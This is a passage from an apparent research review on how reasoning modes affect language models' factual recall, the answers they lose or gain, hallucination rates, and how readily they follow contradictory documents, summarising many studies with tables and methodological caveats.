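With its own rationales, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a related test that left out a few of the questions. So on a single try, meaningless text seems to supply most of the benefit of reasoning. Over the whole range of k, however, no amount of filler matched real reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then declined steadily at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

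Filler had mostly lowered scores when ordinary models had to infer a rule from demonstrations. Either of two differences could explain the opposite result with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was trained to reason, and a factual question has no demonstrations for the filler to push further away.

The other explanation, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Asked directly for the 10th king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the researchers turned reasoning off and gave the model this list without the statement that Birendra was the 10th king, it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with the same amount of filler, it named the seventh king.

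For every question, a second model extracted the facts from the rationale and removed any that only repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the model's own answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the question given the remaining facts. It did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length, whether reasoning was on or off, and the facts recovered most of the gain from full reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts worked as well as the full rationale.

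Some of the remaining facts mentioned the answer in passing, which could have given it away. When the researchers removed every mention, the benefit shrank but stayed well above that of filler. The rationale therefore seems to help the model retrieve what it knows, which is nearly the opposite of suppressing it.

### Stored facts that are hard to reach

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact or that it failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these apart for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as stored if the model, without reasoning, usually gives it when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly. Two follow the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their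 first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By this test, strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning on, that share fell to 11% to 12%. The strongest models could recall 10% to 20% of all the facts only with reasoning.

The gains were largest where recall without reasoning was weakest. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 points for popular pages. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between the two types of question.

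Built-in reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but didn't know directly, and only 5% to 20% of those it hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mostly retrieves facts instead of deducing them. The 40% to 65% probably overstates how many facts were out of reach without reasoning, because a fact counts as known once the model scores above 50% on all four questions about it. A fact that already met that mark on three questions and went from 45% to 55% on the fourth would count as recovered. Gekhman and colleagues' pass@k curves, which don't depend on such a cut-off, lead to the same conclusion about retrieval.

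Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice options. Models can evidently recognise many answers they fail to produce, which may be why reasoning had so little to improve in Sprague and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.

Training also matters. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, argue that reasoning models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and so may not reason about facts as well as they could. They tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches. They compared an empty thinking block, ordinary reasoning, and reasoning after a prompt that also included "think step-by-step":

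| Model | TriviaQA: empty | Reasoning | With cue | Natural Questions: empty | Reasoning | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8% | 91.5% | – | 57.0% | 58.1% |

The empty block lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points. The cue added only 0.8 points on average, but it helped in every case. On competition mathematics, by contrast, the cue slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models.

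Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its score rose by 9.9 points on new TriviaQA questions and by 4.2 on Natural Questions, but by only 0.6 on the harder SimpleQA. After training, its rationales averaged 107 tokens instead of 94 and were no clearer or deeper to a human reader. The trained model often just named the right answer sooner.

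The smallest model gained less than a point from reasoning, which doesn't fit the idea that weaker models gain the most. It may have few facts to retrieve. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. However, recall failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models. Reasoning probably helps most when a model has stored many facts but retrieves them badly.

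### Right answers that disappear

An average gain can hide losses on individual questions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted these losses by running five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking on and off. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Parameters | Right with thinking off | Right to wrong with thinking | Wrong to right with thinking | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers corrected |
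|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 5.4% | 12.3% | 22% | 16% |
| 4 billion | 39.8% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 15% | 20% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14% | 25% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 11% | 26% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 6.3% | 10.2% | 10% | 26% |

The answers that went from right to wrong are the best evidence that reasoning weakens the prior in the sense of impairing recall. The model gave the right fact when asked directly and something else after reasoning. In these cases the rationales often contained remarks such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang, Zheng and colleagues think that the model usually had the right fact available and that the reasoning made the model doubt it.

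Some of these answers would have changed by chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, with or without thinking. If we sample one answer in each mode, a right answer will turn wrong in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and a wrong one will turn right just as often. The counts in both directions are therefore upper limits on how many answers thinking changed. These chance changes cancel out in the net gain, which was between 3.7 and 6.9 points at every model size.

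The larger models lost a smaller share of their right answers and corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. This could be because larger models retrieve facts better when they reason, or because their answers vary less between runs. Running each mode twice would show which explanation is correct.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. In the usual method, a model writes several answers with thinking on, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Training can therefore favour a misleading rationale if the others are worse. The researchers added answers written without thinking to the same group, so when the model does better without thinking, its thinking answers fall below the average. This made two of the models more reliable on factual questions and preserved their general ability in mathematics.

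### Errors passed on from false facts

Factual priming can also introduce errors, because the model recalls the facts itself and any mistake can carry through to the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's rationales. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the rationales with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

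Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared rationales for the same question. They plotted the success rate after false facts against the rate after true ones, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no difference. The slopes are weak evidence by themselves because some of the rates come from as few as ten rationales, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis lowers the slope even when false facts do no harm.

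Another of their tests avoids this problem. For each question, they calculated the model's expected accuracy if it used only some of its rationales:

| Rationales used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

False facts seem to go with wrong answers even among attempts at the same question, but the link looks much weaker than in the pooled figures. The false facts may also not cause the wrong answers, since poor recall on an attempt could produce both. Inserting a false fact into a sound rationale would test this. The selection has limited use for improving accuracy, because a system that can search the web to check each fact could usually look up the answer.

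### More attempts and more errors

Some reasoning models of 2025 made more false statements than their predecessors. OpenAI (2025) reported in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the older o1 answered falsely 16% of the time, o3 33% and the smaller o4-mini 48%. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less, but said more research was needed to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

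The o3 model also gave more correct answers, 59% compared with 47% for o1. OpenAI says it makes more claims overall, both true and false. If these rates are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no clear answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. But o3 was also wrong more often when it did answer, in about 36% of cases compared with 25%, so answering more questions explains only part of its higher rate of false answers. On SimpleQA the difference was smaller, with o3 giving false answers to 51% of questions and o1 to 44%. All three models reason before they answer and have different weights, so these figures can't show how reasoning affects any one model's recall.

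In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the amount of reasoning within each of 14 models and told most of them to say "I don't know" when unsure. Few models became consistently more accurate with more reasoning, and several gave more false answers. GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 points as its average rationale grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens.

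More reasoning mainly changed how often the models guessed instead of declining to answer. In gpt-oss-20b, false answers on SimpleQA increased by 25 points, and 95% of the new ones were on questions that it had declined to answer after less reasoning. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers with more reasoning, and 93% of its improvement on SimpleQA came from declining to answer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes a model increasingly confident in an early guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and was wrong. They also report that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through a rationale at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort rationales were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens.

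Zhao and colleagues also argue that reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact missing from the weights, such as the museum's founding year in the earlier example. This fits the finding that reasoning improves recall, because direct answering recalls much less than the weights contain. They note that turning thinking on can still help, though the gains level off as it gets longer.

More reasoning also doesn't always lead to more guessing. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models where they lack the relevant knowledge, found that reasoning models gave more false answers than other models, but that the rate did not rise with reasoning effort. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was lower at medium effort than at low, but many of its rationales at medium and high effort ran past the token limit, which makes the comparison less reliable.

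### When "reasoning off" still includes reasoning

All of these gains depend on how the experimenter gets the direct answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared asking for only the final answer with writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply. In the second method, the model was stopped after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

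With reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics by 16.0 points over its forced answers, but by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked for only the answer. In the second case, it wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions, often working through the problem anyway. If those long answers were as good as chain-of-thought answers, the prompting could have helped only on the other 21% of questions, and 21% of 16.0 is 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

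Of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. In about one in five pairs of the 29 open-weight models they tested, changing the method reversed which model gained more from reasoning.

None of the paper's benchmarks tests recall from memory. The closest is HotpotQA, which asks about facts from Wikipedia, but each question came with the relevant passages. Reasoning made little difference there, with a median gain of 0.7 points. A model has less to write out when it recalls a name or a date than when it solves an equation, so the problem may be smaller for factual questions.

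There are signs, though, that models in the same families still reason with thinking off. Qwen3-8B did so in its visible answers to mathematics and science questions, according to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026). In Ma and Hewitt's experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 65.5% on competition mathematics with an empty thinking block and 64.9% with reasoning. It could hardly have scored 65.5% without working through the problems after the empty block. Its gains on factual questions may therefore be tiny because it reasoned in both conditions.

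When a model reasons despite being asked to answer directly, the two conditions become more alike, which would hide a benefit or harm from reasoning but is unlikely to create one. It could still distort comparisons between models. On competition mathematics, Ariel and colleagues found that the gain from reasoning rose steeply with a model's ability when they forced models to answer directly, but hardly rose when they only asked them to. If stronger models also reason more in their direct answers to factual questions, weaker models will seem to gain more from reasoning than they really do.

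Forcing a direct answer can cause the opposite error. In the image and video models described earlier, an empty thought lowered scores by up to 6.4 points compared with the official "off" setting. Ma and Hewitt's models lost an average of 6.9 points with an empty block, which is only slightly more, so an unfamiliar format could account for much of that loss. This objection applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' comparison because they used models with a built-in switch.

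Recall experiments could deal with most of this with little effort. The answer is usually a name or a date, so an experimenter can use the official "off" setting, limit each direct answer to a few words, and report how many answers reached the limit.

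## Long reasoning and contrary documents that displace what a model would have said

On the third reading of "weakens the prior", reasoning leads a model to abandon a sound default assumption. The best evidence is *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), in which models were asked to predict students' grades. Several models predicted less accurately as their reasoning got longer.

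### Guessing grades from daily habits

Each prompt gave a student's daily hours of study, sleep, exercise, socialising and extracurricular activities, plus stress level and gender, and asked for a grade between 0 and 10. In the real data, study hours correlate with grades at 0.73, while several of the other features have little or no correlation. Without demonstrations, a model has to rely on its own assumptions, and it would be sensible to assume that study matters most.

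Gema and colleagues tested nine models on data about 500 students, with 0, 8 or 16 demonstrations. In the main set-up, they specified a number of reasoning tokens in the prompt, up to 16,384, and told the model to use all of them. To get direct answers, they turned thinking off in the Claude models and gave the open-weight models an empty thinking block. Only OpenAI's models, which always reason, have no direct-answer results.

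| Effect of more reasoning, no demonstrations | Models |
|---|---|
| Larger errors | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 |
| Mixed or no clear trend | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3, QwQ-32B |
| Smaller errors | Qwen3-32B |

Elsewhere in the paper, Gema and colleagues say that Sonnet 4 and o3 also got worse, so the effect appeared in four to six of the nine models.

They plot the errors without printing the values. The measure is root mean square error, in grade points, which gives large misses extra weight. They count a change only if it exceeds 0.05 points and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The plots for the Claude and OpenAI models run from about 0.5 to 0.9, so reasoning can't have added much more than 0.4 points to their errors. The open-weight models' plots extend to about 1.4.

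With thinking off, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. With more reasoning, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. One student, whose actual grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with thinking off, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In both rationales, it called the study time a good sign but focused on the exercise and short sleep, and concluded that exhaustion would lower the grade.

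Reasoning replaced a sound default with another part of the model's prior that was less useful here, not with information from the prompt. The prompt had no information about how sleep affects grades, so the belief that short sleep is harmful also came from training.

Some of the damage probably came from making the models keep writing. When the models chose how much to write, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse in their longer responses. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 deteriorated less when the prompt said they didn't have to use the whole budget.

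Demonstrations lowered the error of all nine models, and only o3-mini's error still rose with longer reasoning. Opus 4 looked for similar students among the demonstrations and based its prediction on them. For a student who studied 9.5 hours a day, it found one who studied 9.4 hours and had a grade of 8.98. The true grade was also 8.98, and Opus 4 predicted 8.7 with thinking off and 8.9 after long reasoning.

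The "thinking off" response in that example contained several paragraphs of analysis, although the prompt asked for only the answer. This may partly explain why the error stayed flat. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines this problem in six models. Of the 600 outputs in its human evaluation, 402 had text before the answer.

Gema and colleagues also built a version of the data in which students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each group. When the demonstrations came from the student's own group, errors were only 0.2 to 0.25 points, so the models evidently followed the examples over the usual assumption that study helps. Errors rose to 1.2 to 1.5 points when the demonstrations came from another group. Neither result changed noticeably between about 100 and 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

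### Hidden tricks and redefined symbols

Gema and colleagues also observed models treating simple questions as trick questions, as in the coin puzzle described earlier. One of their prompts says "You have a board game and a video game", adds irrelevant details such as a 13% chance that the games are imported, and asks for the number of games. The answer to every question of this kind is 2. Opus 4 got nearly all of them right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. On the board-game question, its reasoning reached 2 more than once, then treated the percentages as clues and gave 26 (13 times 2) as the answer.

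When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason and the prompt had five distracting details, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. The researchers compared responses to the same question, so harder questions can't explain the drop. But a response may also be long because the model has already made a mistake.

Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered the models' accuracy by at most 2 points. Irrelevant numbers are more likely to mislead a model when the question begins with "Calculate".

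Long reasoning can also strengthen a prior. Another set of questions resembled famous paradoxes but asked something trivial, such as how many rooms there are when "a room of n people" has a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday. Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 got worse at these with more reasoning. In their rationales, the models typically named the paradox and then tried to apply its standard solution, which they knew from training.

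Reasoning mostly helps when the prompt makes clear which learned habit the model should drop. Gema and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three older tasks in which an instruction conflicts with a strong prior. One task redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462. Across the nine model-task pairs, performance improved with more reasoning in six and stayed about the same in two. In the ninth, Sonnet 4 became worse at giving a well-known phrase an unfamiliar ending once it started to reason.

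### Little harm on easy questions

Reasoning did not hurt models' performance on easy questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It should have if reasoning often displaced sound defaults, because the direct answer to an easy question is nearly always right. The researchers generated easy questions automatically in 72 subject areas, added some simple mathematics problems, and ran several models with thinking off and on. A typical question is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres.

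| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% |

These scores also limit how many right answers thinking could have turned wrong, even if gains offset those losses in the average. Sonnet 4 got only 0.7% of the questions wrong with thinking on, so at most 0.7% can have gone from right to wrong. For Qwen3-8B the limit is 1.9%. By sampling 128 responses per model, Aggarwal and colleagues did find cases in which a model identified the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. Wang and colleagues found many more losses on trivia questions, where the direct answers were much less reliable.

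The two studies' findings are compatible because their questions are so different. Aggarwal and colleagues kept an automatically written question only if Llama 4 Maverick, a model without a thinking mode, answered it correctly on all eight attempts. Questions that pass this test have one clear answer, which further reasoning will usually confirm. Reasoning can't determine a student's grade in the same way, and every detail about the student is a plausible reason to adjust the prediction.

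Reasoning length and scoring also differ. Sonnet 4 used about 700 thinking tokens per easy question, while the grade prompts required up to 16,384. A drift from 7.2 to 6.7 adds to the error on a grade, but a small change in a model's leaning affects a right-or-wrong score only if it changes the answer.

### Documents that contradict stored facts

A document in the prompt can displace a model's answer much more directly, though published results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the passage was fluent and written to support the false answer, and models followed it about 96% of the time. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) likewise describes models as almost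 always giving the document's answer when the passage is coherent and persuasive.

Jeripity Venkata then ran a new experiment on five models, using 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each "document" was a single sentence stating a false answer. The sentence appeared alone, after a reminder of what the model had answered earlier ("You said..."), or in a conversation where the earlier answer stood in the model's own turn. On 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

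| Model | Right with no document | Document alone | After a reminder | After its own turn | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

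When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time. Instructions had a larger effect than anything else in the study.

The first column shows that the models had the correct answer stored for only 40% to 62% of the questions, so in many cases the document had no correct fact to displace. Results by popularity are more informative, because models are more likely to have stored facts about famous subjects. On the most popular third, four of the models still followed a lone document at least 94% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick did so 72% of the time. Once its own answer was in the conversation, GPT-5.5 followed the document 94.6% of the time on the least popular third and 71.0% on the most popular. Models therefore follow a contrary document less often when their prior is stronger, but mainly when something in the conversation has already brought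 up that prior.

A document is less likely to override a model's stored knowledge when the model has to do more than copy from it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models multi-step questions that combine a counterfactual premise with stored facts. The models often ignored the premise and answered from stored knowledge.

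In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied what the task required while keeping the underlying facts the same. They identified beliefs that a model stated consistently under several wordings, then gave it a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believes that an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

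Across six models, passages that contradicted what a model knew made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, but hurt performance much more when the task required knowledge. When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with an agreeing passage. So it couldn't fully ignore the passage when answering from memory, or its prior knowledge when answering from the passage.

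That 33.7% seems hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which gave the false answer only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The models differ, but differences in the documents probably explain more of the gap. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and warned that it might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and their plausible contradictions came from datasets in which one question has several acceptable answers. A model that changes its answer after reading such a passage may be responding reasonably, even though the task counts the change as an error.

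### Does reasoning make the document more powerful?

None of the experiments on stored facts described so far compares reasoning with direct answers in the same model. Sun and colleagues had models write an explanation before choosing an answer in every task except copying, and Jeripity Venkata didn't vary reasoning at all. Their results show that context can override stored facts, but not that reasoning causes this.

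A follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), comes closer. It tested eight models on 200 questions, half about very famous subjects and half about obscure ones. The eight include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with thinking on and off. But all the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the study compares a written rationale alone with a written rationale plus thinking.

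Turning thinking on made little difference. In about 600 responses each, Claude followed the document 284 times with thinking off and 262 times with it on, while Gemini went from 286 to 298. A third of these responses come from prompts with an instruction to use only the document, which the eight models followed 95% to 99% of the time. That leaves less room for thinking to have an effect, but the two small changes also go in opposite directions.

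Unlike the other studies, *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) compares models with thinking on and off when helpful, irrelevant or misleading information is added to the question. It tests models from the Qwen and Hunyuan families. With no added information, thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points in Qwen and 13.0 in Hunyuan. With misleading information, the gain shrank to 2 or 3 points in Qwen. With two pieces of misleading information, Hunyuan was less accurate with thinking on than off. Misleading text therefore lowered accuracy more with thinking on than off, by about 7 additional points in Qwen and more than 13 in Hunyuan.

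A model that scores higher has more right answers to lose. But if misleading text had spoiled the same share of right answers in both modes, Hunyuan would still have scored higher with thinking than without it, and it didn't. This is the best evidence that reasoning can make a model more easily misled by bad context. It doesn't show that the prior got weaker, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model gave up a stored fact or made a reasoning error.

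Another study suggests that reasoning makes models use a document less. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave models facts from Wikipedia, asked them to write about the topic, and measured what share of the statements in their responses followed from the supplied text. The share was 72% to 76% for four ordinary models, but 50% and 55% for two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen3 235B. When the researchers swapped names in the facts to make them false, the share fell to 65% to 69% for the ordinary models, 46% for o3 and 53% for Qwen3 235B.

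These are different models, so the gap could come from any difference in their training. A reasoning model that uses the whole document and then adds facts of its own will also write a longer answer with a lower share of statements from the document. Tao and colleagues compared prompts on a single model, Llama 3.2 90B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of statements that came from the document, but the responses covered substantially less of it, so the two measures disagree on whether the model relied more on the context.

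### The rationale as self-written context

These mixed results make more sense if a model's rationale acts as more context for its answer. The rationale would then strengthen the influence of whichever source it focuses on, the document or the model's prior knowledge. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) similarly describes a chain of thought as additional context in which a model can keep intermediate results.

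In an invented example, again using log odds, a document favours a false answer by 2 nats and a stored fact opposes it by 1.5, so the net 0.5 nats give the false answer a 62% chance. If the rationale mostly restates the document and adds another 1 nat, the chance rises to 82%. If it mostly recites what the model knows and adds 0.75 nats against the false answer, the chance falls to 44%. An ideal reasoner would not treat the rationale as further evidence, because everything in it was already in the prompt or in memory, and a model that does so counts the same evidence twice.

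When Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and supplied the facts from a model's rationale as ordinary text, the model kept most of the improvement in recall that reasoning had produced. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into models' reasoning. The models could identify these passages when asked, but struggled to recover from them while reasoning. Larger models were, if anything, more easily distracted by short irrelevant passages than smaller ones were.

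Sun and colleagues found that repetition alone can increase a document's influence. They lengthened passages that contradicted what models would have said, either by adding an explanation of the conflict or by repeating the passage to about the same length. Both made models better at answering from the passage, and repetition worked at least as well as explanation. Explanation did more harm when models had to answer from memory. A rationale that quotes a document several times might have a similar effect, but Sun and colleagues only tested text added to the prompt, not text the model wrote.

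The conversation experiment offers weaker support. Three of the five models followed the document less when their earlier answer appeared in their own turn than when the user quoted it, with drops of 9 to 27 points. Models may give their own words extra weight, but only the conversation prompt included the warning that a "new source disagrees", which alone could have made them more cautious.

The rationale can't be the only influence on the answer, because very similar rationales can precede opposite answers. In the follow-up study, Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model accepted the document's claim under one instruction and rejected it under another. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored how similar the two rationales were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for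 rationales about unrelated questions. For example, when asked about Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician, Claude said both times that he was an astronomer, co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then partly accepted the document's claim in one response and rejected it in the other.

In the earlier notation, the rationale r hardly changed, so the instruction must have acted mainly on P(a | X, q, r), the step from rationale to answer. The similarity score somewhat exaggerates how little the rationale changed, because it mostly reflects shared subject matter, and "he is a politician" and "he is not a politician" would score as nearly the same. GPT-4o was the only model whose rationales differed reliably when its answer changed. It stated specific facts in the conversation, but when told to rely on what it knew, it wrote that it had no specific knowledge.

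If a rationale affects a model the way any other text in its context does, editing the rationale is a poor way to find out how the model reached its answer. Models often change a correct answer when a prompt contains a false statement, whoever wrote it. If the answer changes after an edit, that may therefore show only that the model responded to the edited text. An unchanged answer is just as ambiguous, because the model may have recovered the fact the edit removed from its weights.
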